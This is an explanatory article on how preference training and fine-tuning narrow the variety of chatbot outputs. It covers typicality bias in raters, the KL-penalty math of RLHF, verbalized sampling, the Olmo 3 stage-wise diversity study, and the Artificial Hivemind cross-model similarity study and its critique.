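r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

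Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and *r* is the rating. The term r_true is how well the response does its job, π_ref is the probability a base model gives the response, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The strength of raters' taste for familiar text is α, which is zero if they ignore familiarity. When α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher rating.

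To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer, they calculated the average log probability per token under two base models, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which showed that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more probable than the other would get the higher rating about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

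They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the one the base model assigned a higher probability. This happened in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. The share was lowest for a set of summaries rated by people, where the result for one of the five base models was within the margin of error of 50%. Another dataset, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's ratings, so it isn't evidence of human taste. The counts also didn't adjust for quality.

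### From a slight taste to one joke

In symbols, RLHF maximizes the average rating minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the chatbot's probability for each response. The KL divergence is the average of log π − log π_ref over the chatbot's own responses. It is zero if the chatbot still behaves exactly like the reference model, and it grows as the chatbot gives more weight to responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The number β sets how much this penalty counts, so a low β lets the chatbot move further in pursuit of high ratings.

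The best possible chatbot under this rule has a simple form. For a given prompt, slightly raising the probability of response *y* changes the total at the rate r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would raise the total. It follows that log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, or

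π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The next step is to replace *r* with the formula for a biased rating. The noise term drops out because it is the same for every response to the prompt. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose there are three equally good jokes, and the base model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum shows that the trained model tells the jokes about 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. Halving β raises γ to 5 and the first joke's share to 92%.

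Because all three jokes are equally good, this doesn't hurt someone who asks for only one. But typicality bias can also rank a worse joke above a better one. In this example, the third joke would have to be 0.18 points better than the first to get the same rating. If it were that much better, raters without the bias would prefer it to the first about 55% of the time.

The estimate of 0.57 has to be divided by the number of tokens in the response before it goes into the formula for γ. The HelpSteer test used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens. For responses of *L* tokens, the exponent should therefore be 1 + α/(βL). With a β of 0.1 and jokes of 20 tokens, γ is about 1.3, and the three jokes go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 55%, 28% and 17%. A γ of 3 would require a β of about 0.014.

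The measured bias could still matter a lot when responses differ more in style. Among the matched HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation is about 0.6 on the per-token scale, which is worth about 0.35 points of reward. At a β of 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the more conventional response over the other by 33. So a bias of this size would have little effect on the choice between jokes that are about equally likely under the base model, but it could nearly eliminate an unusual way of writing.

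### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses and a probability for each. They reasoned that even if a model gives the same coffee joke every time it is asked for one, its most likely list of five coffee jokes should still contain some variety.

The researchers tested it on poems, stories and jokes. Their automatic measure compares the meaning of responses to the same prompt, and a higher percentage means more diversity. For each task, 30 people also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

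| Task and measure | One response at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic measure, verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, but a plain list without probabilities achieved between 59% and 89% of that gain. In the human ratings, adding probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, where a plain list barely helped, than for jokes, where a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. An LLM judge, rather than the human raters, scored quality and found some decline with both kinds of list, though less in larger models.

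A later comparison, in Liu, Xu and colleagues' *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), was less favourable, finding that verbalized sampling "performs similarly (if not worse than)" asking a model to list every answer it can. Their measure adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible. On a set of open-ended questions, with 200 answers to each, GPT-4o scored 24.8% with a plain list and 19.6% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed the scores more than asking for probabilities did, lowering them to 16.9% and 17.5%.

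The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In both, most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers, since a model writing a list can avoid repeating earlier ones. Liu and colleagues made this comparison only with GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and Zhang and colleagues had found that their method helps more capable models more. The retest also didn't ask people to rate the diversity of poems or stories, where the probabilities had seemed most useful.

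When Liu and colleagues asked for all 50 answers at once instead of one at a time, the average number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. The answers were also much shorter, and those later in each list tended to be worse.

A list also doesn't prevent repetition between users. A thousand people who each ask for five coffee jokes could all get the same five. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, addressed this problem for characters' names. Chatbots' stories remarkably often use Elara or Elias. The researchers had 20 models write stories with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. This made two characters from different parts of the collection 89% less likely, on average, to share a name. Keeping a running count of names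 and avoiding the common ones brought the reduction to 95%. Banning a fixed list of names worked badly, because the models began to overuse other names.

Verbalized sampling also does not recover all of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that replaces some layers of a trained model with the corresponding layers from before post-training. Given the same verbalized sampling prompt, the altered models gave more diverse answers than unaltered ones, with little loss of correctness.

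### A taste for familiarity or for good writing?

The remedy's success is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because asking for five different jokes should produce more variety whatever made the chatbot repeat itself. The case for typicality bias as the cause therefore depends mostly on the rating data.

The main difficulty is that a base model also tends to assign higher probability to fluent, clear text. A garbled sentence is improbable, but raters mark it down because it is garbled. Two answers can be rated equally correct while one is much better organized, and the better-organized answer may well be more probable.

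Raters could favor the more probable answer even if they had no taste for familiarity. Suppose that in half of the pairs, the answers are equally clear and raters choose at random. In the other half, one answer is clearer. It is the more probable answer 80% of the time, and it wins 80% of the time whether or not it is the more probable one. The more probable answer then wins 68% of the pairs in that half (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 59% of all pairs, which is about what Zhang and colleagues found in most of their datasets.

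Their HelpSteer figures suggest there may be such a link. The odds ratios they report imply that the difference in probability between two answers varies only about half as much in pairs matched on correctness as in the full set. Correctness is evidently related to probability, so clarity probably is too. HelpSteer also includes ratings of several other qualities, and matching pairs on those too would be an easy further check.

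Length could also contribute. The first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, so a short text can look improbable just because it is short. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that a story consisting of the word "Silence" scored as extremely improbable. They reduced the problem by including the writing prompt in the calculation, and also adjusted for length when they studied preferences. Zhang and colleagues included the prompt but did not adjust for length, which raters reward heavily in other datasets.

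Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes models themselves prefer predictable text. They followed two families of small open models through training, and had each version write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. Scored by another family's base model, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other. But when the models were asked which story in a pair was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point over training. With only ten writing prompts, the study could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

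This result fits the typicality account a little poorly. If preference data taught models that familiar text is better, we might expect some sign of it when the same models act as judges. But choosing between two stories is different from the training that shaped the models' writing, and the experiment involved no human raters. The researchers also tried to separate predictability from quality by generating less predictable stories, but this broke some of them. A test that isolated people's taste for familiar text would face the same problem.

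Research on a related bias gives another reason to expect that better controls would shrink the effect. LLM judges often seem to favour their own writing, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies in which this preference shrank once researchers accounted for quality. In one study, most of the strong judges' apparent favouritism on checkable tasks was justified, because their answers were right. Raters' apparent taste for typical text may be partly justified in the same way.

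None of this shows that α is zero. The psychology makes some bias plausible, and the HelpSteer result is too consistent to be luck. But training one chatbot on ordinary ratings and another on pairs matched for probability and quality would show how much variety the bias removes, and Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

### What the training objective does by itself

Training could also narrow a chatbot's answers even if its raters had no taste for familiarity. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one answer to another, a chatbot trained only to maximize the reward will give the majority's answer every time.

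The KL penalty prevents this, but it also adds the reference model's biases. Suppose 60% of people prefer a suggestion of coffee to one of tea, while the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. With a β of 1, the trained model's odds of suggesting coffee are the product of the two odds, (60/40) × (90/10), or 13.5 to one, so it suggests coffee 93% of the time. A β of 0.1 raises the preference odds to the tenth power, and the model then suggests coffee 99.8% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically disappear.

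Their proposed solution replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to people's preferences. When the researchers applied this directly to one small model, it produced mostly gibberish, because there are far more meaningless strings of words than meaningful ones. They had to restrict the change to responses that were reasonably probable under the reference model. Keeping the chatbot somewhat close to typical text is therefore useful. Matching preferences in proportion is also a debatable goal. It makes sense for drinks, but a chatbot shouldn't give a wrong answer to a factual question 40% of the time because 40% of people prefer it.

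GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extended the argument by comparing any two responses under the best possible policy:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If two responses get equal rewards, the exponential term is 1, and their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A low β greatly magnifies even a slight difference in reward. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of a low setting, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the better-rated response's probability relative to the other's by about 22,000.

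The three jokes show how this differs from typicality bias.

| Situation | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Equal rewards, any β | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Equal quality, typicality bias (α = 0.2, β = 0.1) | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| No bias, C rated 0.2 higher, β = 0.1 | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| No bias, C rated 0.2 higher, β = 0.02 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

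When all the jokes earn equal rewards, the objective leaves the base model's mix unchanged, including its lean towards joke A. Typicality bias narrows the mix towards the joke that was already the most common. A small difference in reward narrows it towards whichever joke has the higher reward, which here is the least typical one.

A reward model will rarely give three equally good jokes exactly the same score. If one gets an extra 0.05 points by mistake and β is 0.01, training multiplies its odds relative to each of the others by about 150. A chatbot can therefore end up with one joke even if raters love all three equally and don't care about familiarity. Typicality bias is only one possible source of the small differences that training magnifies. But unlike random errors, it always favours familiar text, so it would push answers to many prompts in the same direction.

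GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good responses that are unlikely under the reference model. In the example with equal rewards and a β of 0.1, adding 0.05 points to joke B and 0.09 to joke C would give each joke a third of the total probability. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, this sets α to −β, so that γ is zero. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the change made the outputs of both language models and models that design molecules more varied without lowering quality. Developers could use it whether or not raters have typicality bias.

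### When training misses its own target

The equal-rewards result describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded all valid outputs equally. Across eight random base models, training raised the share of valid outputs to nearly 100%, but the variety of those outputs fell towards zero. The models were extremely simple, with each token depending only on the one before, so they may have been unable to produce only valid outputs and keep the original mix. A large chatbot has much more capacity to do both.

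*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that simplicity isn't the only cause. It analyses a basic training algorithm under ideal conditions, without random noise and with a separate adjustable probability for each response. To get close to the highest possible reward, the penalty's weight, β, has to be small. The penalty then pulls the model back strongly only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially. During training, a chatbot can therefore lose good answers that the final optimum would have kept.

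According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward pushes a model toward a narrower range of outputs, and the KL penalty only counteracts this. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, so that rare good outcomes get a larger reward.

If training had only raised the base model's probabilities to a power γ, users could largely reverse the effect by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this works poorly in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a study of 14 models. The models put most of their probability on a few good continuations, followed by a long tail that mixes good and bad ones, and a higher temperature moves much of the probability to the bad ones. Temperature applies to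 one token at a time, so it can't exactly reverse a change to whole responses, but the finding suggests that the narrowing is more complicated than the formula.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also give two examples of repetition. In one collection of stories by GPT-4, 59% begin with "Once upon a time", which is what a taste for familiar text would produce. When asked to name a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers Valparaíso, Chile. Unless base models also favour Valparaíso, a small accidental advantage during training seems a better explanation than raters' taste for familiar text.

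## Where variety is lost in training: the Olmo 3 study

If preference training is what makes chatbots repeat themselves, a model's answers should still vary after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and become much more alike after preference training. Researchers can check this for any model whose developer releases a copy from each stage of training.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early comparison of SFT and RLHF versions of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instructions, though they suspected that their measures didn't suit longer answers. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which in theory should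 have kept the RLHF version closer to the more varied SFT version, but the summaries became even more alike. Because the comparison began with the SFT version, it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Three ways to train one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, starting from the base model, each with 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each version answered every prompt 16 times.

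The main measure is the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. A separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers, *e*, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the researchers average this over all 120 pairs that 16 answers can form:

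diversity = average of [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have almost nothing in common. The base model averaged 0.32.

Olmo 3's developers trained this base model in three ways. The Think model, which reasons step by step before it answers, went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. The Instruct model, which answers directly, went through the same stages with different data, including examples from several GPT models. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning.

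The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full pipelines, SFT caused most of the total loss. In Instruct, DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. For two sets of news summaries, DPO removed more of Instruct's variety than SFT did (53 points against 20, and 44 against 37), which fits what Kirk and colleagues found for summaries. For stories, SFT removed 56 and 49 points from the two models, while DPO removed 6 and 9.

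The Instruct row doesn't show that diversity partly recovered. The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, so diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level before it rose to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples, which came from more sources for Instruct than for Think. That is plausible, but they compared models others had trained, and no two models differed only in their data. Both models also finished training with about the same diversity, so broader data may have delayed the loss more than it prevented it.

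The RL-Zero models kept their variety (93%) largely because training had changed them less. They had no training in writing stories, and an LLM judge found their stories about as good as the base model's. On a test of school mathematics, the four original RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% right on a single attempt, while Think got 93%.

Karouzos and colleagues also turned off the Think model's reasoning to see whether the reasoning itself made the answers alike. Their conclusion that this did not restore variety holds for most tasks, but their figures show that diversity roughly doubled for all three kinds of summary, while the quality of those summaries fell sharply.

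Studies of related models mostly agree that SFT removes the most variety. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models questions with one-word answers and measured how far each model's answers were from those that language models in general give. For a larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, SFT cut this distance from 5.88 bits to 2.44, while DPO and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 2.15. The variety of the model's own answers fell in a similar pattern. Part of the drop from SFT came from the model learning to answer the questions at all. When asked to pick a word, the base version never said "serendipity" in 199 attempts. The SFT version said it 14% of the time, but preference training weakened this habit, and the rate fell to 7% and then 2% in the later stages.

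*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise found answers from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 strikingly similar straight after SFT. However, SFT doesn't always cause a larger loss of variety than DPO. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many plausible continuations the older Olmo 2 models had at each step of a story. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used another measure on the 7-billion-parameter model and found a drop at every stage.

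### What a comparison of two stories misses

People are most likely to want variety in stories, which also show most clearly why a preference test can overlook its loss. The average distance between stories written for the same prompt was 63% lower for the final Think and Instruct models than for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated an effective number of distinct answers, which is 1 if all 16 answers are identical and 16 if they are completely unrelated. This number fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

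Over the same training, the stories got much better, according to an LLM judge. The judge chose each final model's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Both results can be true because a comparison of single stories measures only average quality. Let π(y) be the probability that a model writes story *y*, and let w(y) be the chance that *y* beats a story by the base model. The model's win rate is the sum over all stories:

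win rate = Σ π(y) · w(y)

Suppose a model can write ten stories for a prompt, and each would win 97% of the time. Its win rate is 97% whether it writes all ten equally often or gives everyone the same one. If one story would win 98% of the time and the others 97%, the model gets its highest win rate by always writing that one. A developer who looks only at win rates can't detect the loss of variety and may even see a higher win rate because of it.

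Something like this seems to have happened at the DPO stage. DPO raised Think's win rate for stories from 96.8% to 98.0% and Instruct's from 93.1% to 96.9%, while the distance between stories fell by another 15% for Think and 18% for Instruct.

Beating the base model is also easy, because nobody has trained it to follow a writing prompt, so the 97% shows that training improved the stories but not that they were good. Counting repeated phrases would have been misleading too, because Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of varied wording even as they became more similar in meaning.

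Whether the narrower model serves people worse depends on how many answers they need. In school mathematics, the base model was right 56% of the time on one attempt, and the most common of its 16 answers was right 80% of the time. Think was right 93% of the time on one attempt, and taking its most common answer added only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly all the same. Think is clearly the better choice for someone who wants one answer. But on a set of programming problems, Think did better than Instruct on a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) and worse when only one of 16 attempts had to work (95.7% against 98.2%). A company that can test many programs automatically might reasonably choose Instruct.

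### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, so a model that stops making mistakes will give more similar answers. To separate this effect from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. The table gives the results for the Instruct model. Each pair lists the base model's diversity first, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

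| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

In the programming task, nearly all of the apparent loss of variety came from removing programs that didn't work, but in the instruction task, the good answers became much more alike. Stories can't be checked for correctness, but a base model may depart from the prompt or produce something that isn't a story, which would inflate its score for variety.

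Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built a measure of variety that gives no credit for bad answers. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that described an input and let the model decide what to do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always gave the same outputs. The score for each task was the number of different valid programs divided by 32, the total number written.

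By this measure, models trained on preferences produced more diverse output than SFT models, by 0.77 standard deviations for programs and, on a similar measure, 1.54 for stories. This is the strongest published challenge to the view that preference training destroys variety. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-trained models produced less varied output. Their overall diversity score for programs was higher because many more of their programs were valid.

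Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and 8 of those are distinct. A preference-trained model also writes 32, of which 24 are valid and 14 of those are distinct. The preference-trained model scores higher, 14/32 against 8/32, although 42% of its valid programs are duplicates, compared with 20% of the SFT model's.

The result for stories depends even more on how the researchers combined quality with diversity. An LLM judge rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was:

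quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Two mediocre stories with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.20. Two good stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32, even though they are much more alike. Without the quality ratings, the preference-trained models' stories were 2.39 standard deviations less diverse than the SFT models'.

Shypula and colleagues' score is more useful for a novelist who generates 32 ideas and throws away the bad ones, because it rises when a model supplies more ideas worth keeping. It is less useful for judging what happens when thousands of people each ask for one story. They will all get better stories from the preference-trained model, but those stories will have more in common.

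### How much is due to human taste?

The Olmo results are weak evidence about what people like. Many of the preference pairs came from a rule of thumb or from a GPT model's judgements, so DPO could have narrowed the answers even if human raters didn't prefer familiar text. A large loss of variety at SFT also doesn't prove that preferences are harmless, because the SFT examples came partly from models such as GPT-4, which had already been through preference training. A new model that imitates them can pick up their habits before its own developers have collected any ratings.

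Imitation doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question match. If people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the probability that two random people give the same answer is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. If a model chooses those options 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the probability that two of its answers match is 0.665, or 1.75 times as high.

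Before this training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human answers to imitate, all four came close to 1. On a set of programming solutions, some models began with more variety than human programmers and others with less, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level. SFT therefore seems to give a model roughly the variety of the text it imitates, so a model trained on examples from two chatbots would be about as varied as those two chatbots.

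Another reason for caution about the Olmo study is that its models have 7 billion parameters, and larger models may lose more variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories written by base and chat versions of Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, recording features such as the setting and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of chat models. The researchers suggest that a bigger model copies its SFT examples more closely, including their lack of variety.

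### Training that keeps more variety

Several groups have tried to keep variety by rewarding it during training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to ordinary RLHF. On summaries, this raised output diversity by 16.66% for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, but by only 6.22% for one with 7 billion. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), Cao, Peng and colleagues had models write several replies at once in role-playing conversations, then rewarded replies that won pairwise comparisons and replies that were far in meaning from their group's average. In models with no more than 3 billion parameters, this produced about 30% more clusters of distinct replies than a standard method.

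*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a much larger gain with Qwen3-8B. During training, the model receives six copies of each prompt, each assigning it a different role (role 1, role 2 and so on). Each answer is rewarded for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Without the threshold, the model could get the reward by writing nonsense.

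After this training, the average distance between answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to good but unusual answers. Average accuracy on seven general tests was also 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. The training reward and the distance score measure nearly the same thing, so the score probably overstates the gain in variety. But a simple count also improved. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades, up from 18.

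The extra variety appears only when the prompts contain different role numbers. If everybody sends the same plain question, the model behaves much as usual. A company could fix this by adding a random role number to each conversation without showing it to the user.

Springer and colleagues change the training much earlier. They put a short description of the topic, events and people before each document in the base model's training data. During SFT, the model learns to write an answer that fits a given description, but it isn't trained on which descriptions to choose. When a user makes a request, the model first writes a description, drawing on the range of subjects in the base model's training data, and then writes an answer from it. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between an ordinary SFT model and its base model. Developers can't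 add the method to a finished chatbot, because the base model has to be trained with the descriptions.

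## Do different chatbots give the same answers? The Artificial Hivemind study and its re-examination

Even if training narrows each chatbot's answers, the public could still get a variety of answers if chatbots from different companies differed from one another. Each might settle on a different joke about coffee, for example. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots differ in this way and concluded that they mostly don't. Other researchers re-examined the study in September 2026 and disputed how it had measured sameness, but they also found a good deal of it.

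### More than 70 models, 100 prompts

Jiang and colleagues started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had a GPT-4o model pick out about 26,000 requests that allow many good answers, such as a joke about electric vehicles or a motto for a social media page. They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They also showed people a sample of the requests, and the majority judged 89% of the sample to be open-ended.

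They compared two answers by turning each into a list of numbers, as the Olmo 3 researchers did, but reported similarity instead of distance. A score near 1 means the two answers are very alike. The score combines subject, vocabulary, format and ideas, so a high score doesn't show which of these the answers share.

In 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the fifty answers had an average pairwise similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models. Answers to unrelated prompts usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

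Changing the wording of a prompt made little difference to how similar the answers were. The researchers had a GPT-4.1 model paraphrase each of 30 prompts four times, and collected answers from 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, and answers to different wordings 0.781. The models' answers also varied only slightly more when a prompt was judged to have many reasonable answers. Similarity averaged 0.800 for prompts that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

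In another test, the researchers pooled the answers of 25 models to each prompt and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, they would all have come from one.

### A stricter baseline

The re-examination's main objection is that answers to unrelated prompts are too weak a baseline for judging similarity. For example, a description of an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen differ in subject and vocabulary. Any two sensible answers to the same question will look more alike than those do, whoever wrote them.

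The critics proposed comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Jiang and colleagues gave them answers from 43 models, which the critics sorted by idea in two ways. A program grouped answers to 50 prompts by their lists of numbers, and a Claude model read the answers to 15 prompts and labelled each answer's main idea.

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
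|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (Claude's labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (program's groups) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs in the original study | above 0.8 in most cases | 61% or more |

The 61% was measured with min-p sampling, a setting that lets a model choose less likely words unless their probability is too far below that of the most likely word. Jiang and colleagues had hoped it would produce more variety. The share was at least as high with the usual settings.

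Two answers with different ideas often reach a score of 0.8, so that score is much less remarkable than it first appears. But the original pairs passed the mark two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so the stricter baseline doesn't remove the effect. The baseline also allows a rough estimate of how often the models repeated ideas. If every pair with the same idea scored above 0.8, and 20% of the other pairs did, about half of all pairs would have to share an idea to reach 61% overall. With 32% instead of 20%, the figure is about 43%. Some pairs with the same idea surely score below 0.8, which would make the true share higher. But two answers from one model may share habits of style that raise their score even when their ideas differ, which would make it lower.

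The critics also checked how well the score separates pairs of answers that share an idea from pairs that don't. Given one pair of each kind, the pair that shared an idea scored higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example of differences the score can miss. Two answers to a request for an example of a linear graph had a similarity of 0.852. Three people who compared them rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5 on average, with 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Both answers described a path, but their definitions contradicted each other, which would matter to a student. A count of pairs above 0.8 would still include these two as near-duplicates.

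The test with eight models also lacked a proper comparison. If the answers contained no trace of which model had written them, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the number would be if 25 varied writers had answered the same prompts.

### One river

The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models on a two-dimensional chart and described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Such a chart reduces the long list of numbers representing each answer to two, and in the 43-model set it keeps only about 18% of the variation.

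The critics had a Claude model record what each answer compared time to. It read 2,150 of the original answers and 750 new ones from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| | Original answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Second most common | 4.5% (thief) | 18.4% (sculptor) |
| Weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The percentages for the new answers add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The original answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, including a dance partner and a tape player, but no sizable second cluster. The rare metaphors overstate the variety, because many of them came from a few models that replied with a list. Of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

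The critics were right that the original description was wrong, but in this example their correction makes the chatbots look even more alike. This is a problem for preference tests, because if a website drew two of those 617 answers at random and asked a visitor to vote, both would be about rivers 72% of the time (0.851 × 0.851). In those cases, the visitor could vote for the better sentence about a river but couldn't ask for a different subject.

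However, time was an unusually favourable example for Jiang and colleagues. The critics asked for metaphors about 12 subjects and found that the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, compared with 23% for nature and 24% for food and hope. Only "change" was more repetitive, at about 72%.

Newer models still seem to have this problem. Across the 15 models and 12 subjects, the similarity between answers from the same model averaged 0.805, close to the original result.

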